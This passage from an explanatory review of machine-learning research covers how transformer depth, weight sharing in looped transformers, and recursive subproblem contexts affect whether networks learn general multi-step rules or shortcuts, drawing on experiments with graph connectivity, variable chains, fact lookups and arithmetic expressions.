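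Training graphs that were too easy also caused problems. One-layer networks trained on graphs with a diameter of up to 2 handled short chains but not slightly longer ones. With a maximum of 4, just above their limit, they struggled with both. A maximum of 3 gave the best balance. Networks trained with a few graphs above the limit were still perfect on the test chains as long as the matrix-power part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

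The theory doesn't fully explain why deeper networks failed in the original experiment. Two connected nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 steps apart, and three layers can reach 27 steps, so no training graph was too hard for a three-layer network. Random graphs rarely contain very long paths, and the experiments with easy graphs suggest that this could explain the failure on chains. The shortage of long paths can't explain the failure on cliques, where connected nodes are only one step apart. The analysis of training also assumes non-negative weights and a simplified loss, and real training may favour degrees for reasons the analysis leaves out.

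Features of a graph other than its diameter also matter. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studies transformers that learn the connections of a single directed graph during training. On a grid, comparing the coordinates of two nodes is enough to tell whether one can reach the other. The researchers therefore expected grids with few dimensions to be easier to learn than a collection of separate chains, where comparing a single coordinate per node is not enough.

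### Easy examples for the lower layers

A network may also fail to learn a rule even when it is capable of solving every training example. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task that alternates between rearrangements given in the input and fixed, hidden ones that the network has to learn. They compare it to a prompt with the facts that John is a quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, followed by the question of which day he plays. Answering requires knowing that quarterback is a football position, which is not in the prompt.

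With k rearrangements of each kind, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough (when k is a power of two), because each layer after the first can double the number of steps covered. That makes three layers for k = 4 and five for k = 16. But Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods used to model gradient descent, learning this from full-length examples alone requires a number of examples or a running time that grows exponentially with k. The information needed to identify the hidden rearrangements grows only in proportion to k. Learning is hard because a partly correct solution does no better than a wrong one, so training gets no signal that it is making progress. Parity is hard to learn for a similar reason.

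Shorter examples provide this signal. If training starts with one-step examples and then moves on to two steps, four and so on, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with k. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works, because the layers still learn in order. Until a layer has learned something, it spreads its attention evenly, and its output contains nothing the layer above could learn from. Once the first layer can do one step, the second can learn to combine two such steps, and so on.

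In experiments that followed the theory closely, a five-layer network learned k = 16 in stages, and a four-layer network learned k = 8 from mixed data. The proofs and these experiments fix part of each layer's weights by hand and use very large gradient steps. However, a standard transformer showed the same contrast, failing to learn k = 4 from examples of that length alone but succeeding with 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the data.

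The network can solve the long examples here once its lower layers work, whereas it could not solve the graphs that Ye, Fu and colleagues removed in the connectivity experiments. Using long examples is therefore compatible with the advice from those experiments to remove hard ones. In both cases, training succeeds when each layer reduces the training loss by doing its part of the intended rule. Ma and Sojoudi similarly prove that two-layer transformers can learn graph search from suitably chosen data and apply it to new graphs.

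Training on short examples also has limits when the test is much longer. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained networks on fragments of long chains. For example, if a chain started with A = 100, B = A + 1 and C = B + 2, training showed only short pieces of it, mixed with irrelevant letters. The networks wrote out every step. In the test, they had to produce the whole chain of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

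Without a worked example in the prompt, the networks calculated the values correctly but almost never put the letters in the right order. Adding one example of a complete chain with different values improved performance sharply. The networks needed at least two layers and two heads for this because, as the results on induction heads would suggest, a single layer could not copy the order of the letters from the example. Even with two layers, the fragments had to be long enough. Performance rose markedly once they reached about 0.3 times the length of the test chain, or three letters for a chain of ten.

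### Extra layers can speed up learning

The best evidence that depth makes a rule easier to learn comes from tasks that a shallower network also masters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained networks on number sequences in which each number depends on the previous two:

qₜ = a₁qₜ₋₁ + a₂qₜ₋₂ (mod 127)

With a₁ = a₂ = 1, for example, 13 and 21 are followed by 34. One-layer networks generalised to new sequences but needed much more training than two-layer ones. To find out which rule the networks had learned, the researchers replaced the early part of a sequence with random numbers and kept a short stretch that followed the intended rule. Both one-layer and two-layer networks continued this stretch correctly at least 98% of the time, so one layer was enough to learn the intended rule.

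More layers also helped with harder versions of the task. When the input included a label for the rule to use at each step, two layers could learn 10 rules and four layers could learn 20. When the networks had to infer the rule from the sequence, those trained on all the rules at once never learned more than four, even with six layers. Introducing the rules one at a time raised this to five rules with two layers and ten with four layers. Changing the order of the training data therefore helped more than adding layers alone, and it helped the deeper network most.

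Width could sometimes replace depth. A deeper network could recover hidden numbers step by step, but a wide two-layer network could instead store several formulas and pick one that used only visible numbers. If q₈ is hidden in the example above, q₉ = 2q₇ + q₆ gives the answer directly. This formula is a shortcut only in the computational sense, since it is exactly correct.

Another kind of shortcut appeared when each number was the sum of the previous three. The formula qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄ then gives the same results using only two numbers, but it can't predict the fourth number in a sequence because it needs the number four places back. Networks readily learned this kind of formula and had difficulty learning the original rule, unless the shortcut could only start much later in the sequence. Giving the first prediction 40 times its usual weight in the loss suppressed the shortcut without adding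 layers, though learning was then slower at later positions.

A network with extra layers may not use them. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports an experiment in which attention layers were switched off in four-layer networks that had been trained to sort. Some networks needed only the first attention layer, others the first two or three, and others all four, and the initial weights influenced the outcome. Only networks that used at least two layers generalised to longer lists.

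Extra layers helped transformers chain stored facts together, but mainly at chain lengths seen in training. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers often learned longer chains than a four-layer one, which managed only two or three hops. None generalised to chains with more hops than those in training.

### Depth with a fixed number of parameters

Adding a layer also adds parameters, so a deeper network may do better simply because it is larger. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) addressed this by narrowing the feedforward networks as they added layers. They pretrained three groups of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, on the same web text. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that test how they handle unseen combinations, such as translating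 English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning.

Deeper models generalised better, but the gains levelled off quickly. On COGS, accuracy stopped improving after four to six layers, whatever the size of the model. On a version of COGS with simpler output, and on questions about US geography, two to four layers were enough. The pattern was less regular when models turned active sentences into passive ones. Since the two versions of COGS test the same linguistic combinations, the difference suggests that some of the extra layers helped with the output format instead of the combinations.

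Deeper models were also better at predicting ordinary text, which could have explained their advantage. Petty and colleagues therefore compared models at points in pretraining when they predicted text equally well, and at points in fine-tuning when they had the same in-distribution loss. The deeper ones still generalised better. But because total size was fixed and every layer kept the same amount of attention, a deeper model had more attention in total and less feedforward capacity. The experiment can't separate the effect of more consecutive steps from that of more attention.

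The gains were also mostly limited to familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it had appeared only as a subject in training. Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting than in training. The three-layer and 12-layer models of Pruthi and colleagues also failed on new sequences of bijections.

### Later layers in pretrained models

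If depth limits how many facts a language model can combine in one pass, we would expect the model to use more of its layers on harder questions. Earlier studies found little sign of this. In 2025, Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the second half of a model's layers changes the residual stream much less than the first half, and found no evidence that later layers combine intermediate results. Hu and colleagues found no systematic link between a task's difficulty and the share of its layers a model uses.

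In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that these tests were too coarse, because they averaged over many output tokens and defined difficulty loosely. They instead used short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model had to complete a sentence about Elizabeth's relation to Michael with one word. The stories required 2 to 10 hops, and the pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters.

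In several of the larger models, the logit lens showed the correct answer a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Activation patching indicated that models generally used more layers to combine information from across the story when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence. The patching tests used at most 30 stories per setting, and the models are small compared with the strongest ones of 2026.

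The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories of up to 10 hops, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA, which trained only small corrections to the attention layers. All the models learned to answer questions about new stories of the lengths used in training. The models with all their weights changed made the clearest use of extra layers for harder stories, but they did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops. The LoRA models used less of their depth but kept their accuracy on the longer stories.

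Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had learned to use all their layers on the training lengths and so had none left for longer chains. However, the LoRA models' success is not clear evidence that they had learned to follow longer chains. The family trees span only three generations, so long stories contain many brothers and sisters, and adding a sibling usually doesn't change the answer. A model could therefore do well on some long stories by skipping the sibling steps.

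## Reusing layers and writing out steps

Looped transformers apply the same layer weights repeatedly, and they avoid running out of layers on longer chains because they can use more repetitions at test time than in training. Models that write out intermediate results also avoid running out of layers, because each token they write starts another pass through them. Both methods allow more consecutive steps, but the network still has to learn a rule that uses them.

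### One set of weights for every step

An ordinary three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where each layer has its own weights. If the task is to follow a chain one link at a time, the third layer only ever receives inputs that two other layers have already processed. Training doesn't require it to handle the first link or the tenth, so it can learn a special case that works only in its place. A looped network computes f(f(f(x))) with a single set of weights θ, and its gradient is a sum over the repetitions:

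∂loss/∂θ = Σᵣ ∂loss/∂θᵣ

Here θᵣ stands for the weights as used in repetition r. If a change to the weights helps in the third repetition but does more harm in the others, gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a change helps in every repetition, they all contribute to moving the weights that way. Once f can follow any link, longer chains only need more repetitions.

Sharing weights favours a general rule but doesn't guarantee one, because the vectors change from one repetition to the next and f can respond to the difference. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained models to walk eight steps along a graph by repeating a two-layer block, with a loss on only the final answer. Predictions read out after each repetition showed that a single model could use different algorithms in different repetitions. Some models had only six repetitions, so they could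 not have completed the walk by taking one step in each.

### Following a chain of assignments

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, compared the two designs on a task they called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations). The input is a shuffled list of assignments, such as

d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1

and the network has to give the value of every variable. The plain method starts from a = +1 and follows the chain to b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1. The researchers trained BERT, whose layers have separate weights, and ALBERT, which repeats a single layer. Every input contained 12 variables, but training gave feedback only on the first six in the chain. The later variables therefore tested longer chains without making the input longer.

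Both networks learned the first six variables. BERT was only somewhat better than guessing on the seventh, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than guessing on the ninth. ALBERT got the seventh right as soon as it had learned the first six, as we would expect if it was reusing a step it had already learned.

To check this, the researchers trained a probe on each layer to read a variable's value from its vector. In ALBERT, the layer at which a value became readable rose fairly steadily with the variable's place in the chain, more so than in BERT. Varying the number of repetitions between 6 and 12 during training improved ALBERT's results on longer chains, because the network then had to keep a finished answer intact through further repetitions. But the rule it learned was still far from a perfect loop, which would have resolved one variable per layer and so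 all 12 variables in 12 layers.

BERT seemed to use a different method on chains of the trained length. The value of the last variable depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even, so a network can find it with the counting method from the parity task. The example has two minus signs, so d = +1, and the network can find this without knowing b or c. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues describe BERT as finding the last value first in this way, then filling in the rest from both ends of the chain.

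### More layers without a better rule

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, examined how this difference depends on the number of layers. They replaced the signs with symmetries of a triangle and trained the networks on three versions of the task, one after another. In each version, a variable could have one of two values, and each assignment either kept the previous value or switched it. They trained the networks on chains of four variables and tested them on chains of up to six.

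After training on the first version, 12-layer BERT and ALBERT models both reached 100% on the fourth variable. On the fifth and sixth, BERT scored about 50%, which is chance level, while ALBERT generalised.

The researchers then varied the number of layers and attention heads. BERT could learn chains of four with two layers if it had enough heads, but it did not generalise reliably to the fifth variable with any number of layers up to 12. Some of the largest BERT networks did worse on the trained length. ALBERT needed at least four layers to learn the chains and at least six to be nearly perfect on the fifth variable.

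A two-layer ALBERT can perform as many consecutive steps as a two-layer BERT, so depth can't explain why only BERT learned the task with two layers. BERT's two layers can do different jobs, such as counting and then reading off the answer. ALBERT's layers share the same weights, and four layers for four variables is what we would expect if each layer resolved one variable. Sharing weights made the training data harder to fit with few layers, and apparently ruled out some of the methods that fail on longer chains. BERT's failures don't support the idea that having too few layers causes shortcuts, since networks with plenty of layers failed too.

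Redman and colleagues looked for the two methods directly by comparing networks with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, the tokens of each assignment attended mainly to the preceding assignment, as a step-by-step method requires. This pattern was strongest in the later layers and strengthened after training on the second version of the task. In BERT, the pattern was weaker and faded in the later layers, where all output tokens attended mainly to the same token in the first assignment.

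However, attention patterns alone are weak evidence. In the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, some attention heads predicted which rule a network followed but did not carry out that rule. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal test of whether ALBERT's attention performs a loop. Activation patching could provide one by changing the value of one variable inside the network and checking whether the later variables change with it.

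ALBERT also has far fewer parameters than BERT, which could by itself favour a simpler rule. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues had tested this with a "thin" BERT, narrowed to about as many parameters as ALBERT, and it did no better than chance even on the trained length. Redman and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters is unlikely to explain the difference. But the thin BERT is a poor control, because a network that can't fit its training data has learned no rule to apply to longer chains. The layer comparison is better evidence because it included many smaller BERT networks that did learn the task, and none of them generalised as well as the full ALBERT.

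Sharing weights did not help with every kind of unfamiliar chain. In another experiment, the three versions had one value in common, so a chain could pass from one version to another. The six-layer ALBERT trained on the versions separately was about 35% accurate on the fifth variable of these mixed chains, slightly above chance. Mixing old examples into the later training raised this to nearly 60%, compared with 85% for a network trained on mixed chains from the start. BERT failed in a similar way.

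The researchers then trained the networks on chains that joined each new version to the earlier ones, ending with the full task. This brought ALBERT close to the level of a network trained on the full task throughout. BERT stayed below that level, even though its training also ended with the full task. According to Redman and colleagues, the shortcut BERT had learned at the beginning had become entrenched.

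### Looking up facts with the same layers

Two-hop questions about stored facts provide a cleaner test of shared weights. An ordinary transformer has to store a fact twice to use it in both look-ups, and training doesn't reward storing a second copy of the isolated facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* reports an experiment on data of the same design and size as Wang and colleagues' data. An ordinary eight-layer network again failed to answer questions that combined two isolated facts. A network that ran the same four layers twice learned to answer them, with half as many layer weights and the same number of consecutive steps.

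The looped networks fitted their training data after about 100 passes through it. They then learned to answer new questions about connected facts and, only after thousands of passes, questions about isolated ones. Networks that repeated their layers more times learned faster. Accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 passes with four repetitions, compared with 7,000 with two.

The researchers then trained looped networks on longer chains of facts, with 200 entities and 10 relations. Training began with two hops and added another hop whenever accuracy on new questions reached 95%, until the network could learn no more. With the same number of repetitions as in training, the networks failed on longer chains than they had learned. Additional repetitions in the test extended their reach:

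| Repetitions in training | Longest chains learned | Longest chains answered with extra repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

Extra repetitions helped only networks that had trained with more than four. Among networks trained on the same chains of up to 12 hops, those trained with six repetitions reached 14 hops and those trained with eight reached 19. Part of the difference in the table therefore comes from the number of repetitions rather than from longer training chains.

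The course of training also suggests that the networks had learned a reusable step. In one run with a varying number of repetitions, learning chains of up to four hops took more than 1.3 million training steps. After that, each additional hop, up to 22, took fewer than 8,000.

Extra repetitions help only up to a point. As the number of repetitions increased, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The researchers call this decline "overthinking". Varying the number of repetitions during training slowed it. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees about how far a trained looped transformer can go beyond its training depth and when further repetitions become harmful.

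The initial weights also affected the results. The main experiments set some of them to zero so that each repetition initially left the vectors unchanged. With ordinary random initialisation, five runs that differed only in their starting weights ranged from no improvement on longer chains to clear improvement. Looping the layers therefore makes longer chains possible, but training does not reliably achieve them.

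### The 80-hop result

An earlier version of the same experiment seemed far more successful, with networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops doing well even at 80. This would have required the networks to resolve several hops in a single layer, so the researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the chain mattered.

They took a 60-hop question that the network answered and a second, random one. They replaced the first question's internal vectors one at a time with the corresponding vectors from the second, for every token and every layer in every repetition, and measured how much each replacement changed the right answer's lead. The large effects were concentrated on the last few relations in the chain. If the network had followed the whole chain, replacing the vectors of early relations should have affected the answer too. The network had learned to infer the answer from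 the last few relations and ignored most of the chain.

A suffix can reveal the answer when different starting entities lead to the same answer. Many people share an employer, and many employers are in the same country, so a question ending in "employer, country" has few possible answers, whoever it starts from. As a rough example, suppose each relation maps every one of 200 entities to a random entity. On average, about 126 are possible answers after one relation, but only about 32 after ten. Longer chains can then be easier to guess, so a test that only adds hops increasingly rewards the shortcut.

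The researchers removed the shortcut by making each relation a permutation, so that no two entities lead to the same one. All 200 entities remain possible after any suffix, and the answer depends on the starting entity and every relation. The results in the table above come from this new dataset. Going from 16 hops to 24 is much less impressive than going from 40 to 80, but it is much better evidence that the network applies a rule repeatedly. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also examines whether successful extrapolation in looped transformers implies faithful step-by-step computation.

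### A loop that stops working at ten hops

Even when a network passes information along step by step, its rule may stop working after a certain number of steps. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) repeated a single layer up to 20 times to decide whether a directed graph contains a path from one node to another. Each node could attend only to its neighbours and itself, so information moved at most one edge per repetition. A learned gate controlled how much each repetition changed the vector, and initially kept 88% of the previous one.

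Training used paths of up to five hops and five to eight repetitions. The network answered every test question of up to eight hops correctly when it had at least as many repetitions as hops, but performed at chance with one repetition fewer than the number of hops. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers reached 77% accuracy at six hops and fell to chance at eight.

At ten hops, the looped network's accuracy also fell to chance, even with 20 repetitions. It had enough steps, so the cause must lie in the rule it had learned. A rule that passed on the information perfectly at every step would work for ten hops as well as for eight. Widening the network's vectors from 128 to 256 numbers raised average accuracy at ten hops to 84%, and with 384 numbers, accuracy was between 88% and 100% in all five runs. At 12 hops, networks of every width were still at chance.

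Chen also tested the looped design on two tasks without the restriction to neighbours. It scored 95% on nested logical expressions deeper than those in training, but an ordinary transformer with about six times as many parameters scored 97%. The looped network averaged only 60% on longer chains of family relations described in shuffled sentences. Its clear advantage was on the graph task, where the restriction already forced information to move one edge at a time.

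We might expect a loop to work better if training also corrected the earlier repetitions. Chen tried this on the graph task by requiring the final answer after every repetition, using the networks with 256 numbers per vector:

| Repetitions that count towards the loss | Accuracy at 10 hops, enough repetitions | Accuracy at 12 hops, one repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Last only | 84% | 50% |
| Mainly the last, with a small weight on all | 50% | 69% |
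| All equally | 51% | 65% |

After one repetition, no information can have travelled 12 edges, so accuracy above 50% in the last column must come from a shortcut. Chen suggests that the network estimated the answer from the density of the graph or the number of edges at the starting node, much as the connectivity networks of Ye, Fu and colleagues relied on node degrees. Such guesses reduced the loss because training required an answer before the network had run enough repetitions to compute it. Average training accuracy over all repetitions rose from 88% to 97%, while accuracy on longer paths fell.

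### Shortcuts in the written steps

A scratchpad makes a model write out intermediate results instead of guessing the final answer early, but the model can still generalise poorly. In Liu and colleagues' parity experiments, a scratchpad helped on longer strings only when the network also had a recency bias, and step-by-step models can still fail when operations appear in unfamiliar positions. The written steps can also be a source of shortcuts.

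In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The full-trace model wrote all the steps in one text and could read all of it. The recursive model started a separate text for each subproblem and passed only the result back to the larger problem. Both models had the same basic design and were trained on the same expressions.

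Both models were almost perfect on new expressions from the training distribution once they had enough data. The researchers then trained them on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. On calculations between 1.5 and 2 times that length, the full-trace model was right 14% of the time and the recursive model more than 99%. This difference is not good evidence of a shortcut, because the models learned a separate vector for each position. The full-trace model had to use position vectors it had never used in training, whereas the recursive model restarted its position count with every subproblem.

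To test for shortcuts, the researchers planted misleading signals in the trace. Suppose an inner calculation gives z, and the outer problem raises z to the fourth power and adds another number, y. In training, they chose y so that the final answer was always z. If z = 3, the fourth power is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1, and adding y = 2 gives 3. A full-trace model can therefore copy the 3 from its earlier steps without doing the addition. In the test, y changes. With y = 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

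The recursive model can't copy the 3, because the text for the outer addition contains only the 1. It can't recover the 3 from the 1 either, since the fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 all end in 1.

Yang and colleagues tested six such signals, with 300 test expressions for each:

| Signal that matched the answer in training | Full-trace accuracy | Full-trace answers that followed the signal | Recursive accuracy |
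|---|---|---|---|
| An inner result | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number from a calculation whose result is thrown away | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions where an inner result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

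The full-trace model had scored at least 99.7% in distribution on all six, but most of its test errors matched the planted signal. Correct written steps therefore don't guarantee that the final answer depends on them in the intended way.

### Why hiding part of the text helps

The theory behind these tests starts from a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. If that rule takes k bits to describe and there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

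(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For k = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. A 500-bit shortcut that fits the same examples gets a better bound of 0.35%. Yang and colleagues also prove that a full-trace transformer can imitate the recursive one with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Being able to read the whole trace therefore has little downside in distribution. Outside the training distribution, the bound doesn't show whether the chosen rule is the intended one.

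They also prove that if the full-trace learner has found a rule shorter than any that reads only the current subproblem, there must be at least one training subproblem that it solves inside the training trace but gets wrong when the subproblem is presented alone. If its rule gave the right answer to every training subproblem presented alone, the same rule would work for a learner that reads only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer.

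This explains how a shorter rule could cause the failures, but the experiments did not measure the length of any rule the transformers learned. Simplicity is a plausible reason for a model to copy an inner result. It is less obvious why adding up the positions of zeros would be simpler than adding two digits, yet the full-trace model followed that signal in 70% of its answers.

The proposed remedy is to solve each subproblem in its own context, so that the network can't use anything outside it. The recency bias in the parity experiment worked similarly. Isolation also makes a familiar subproblem look the same in a large calculation as in a small one. But this applies only to subproblems that occurred in training. On calculations more than five times the training length, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76%. It was 85% when the researchers excluded calculations that included a context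 longer than any in training.

The planted tests don't show how much isolation would help on ordinary data. The researchers put each signal where only the full-trace model could read it. They excluded variants in which the recursive model could recover the signal from the result passed back to it, because it could then learn the same shortcut, and variants in which the outer context didn't contain enough information to choose the right result. Isolation therefore depends on dividing the problem well. In these experiments the division came from the structure of the expressions, and the training traces marked where each subproblem began and ended. With a question in ordinary language, someone or something has to decide what each subproblem needs, and if the context leaves out a relevant fact, the model can't find the right answer.
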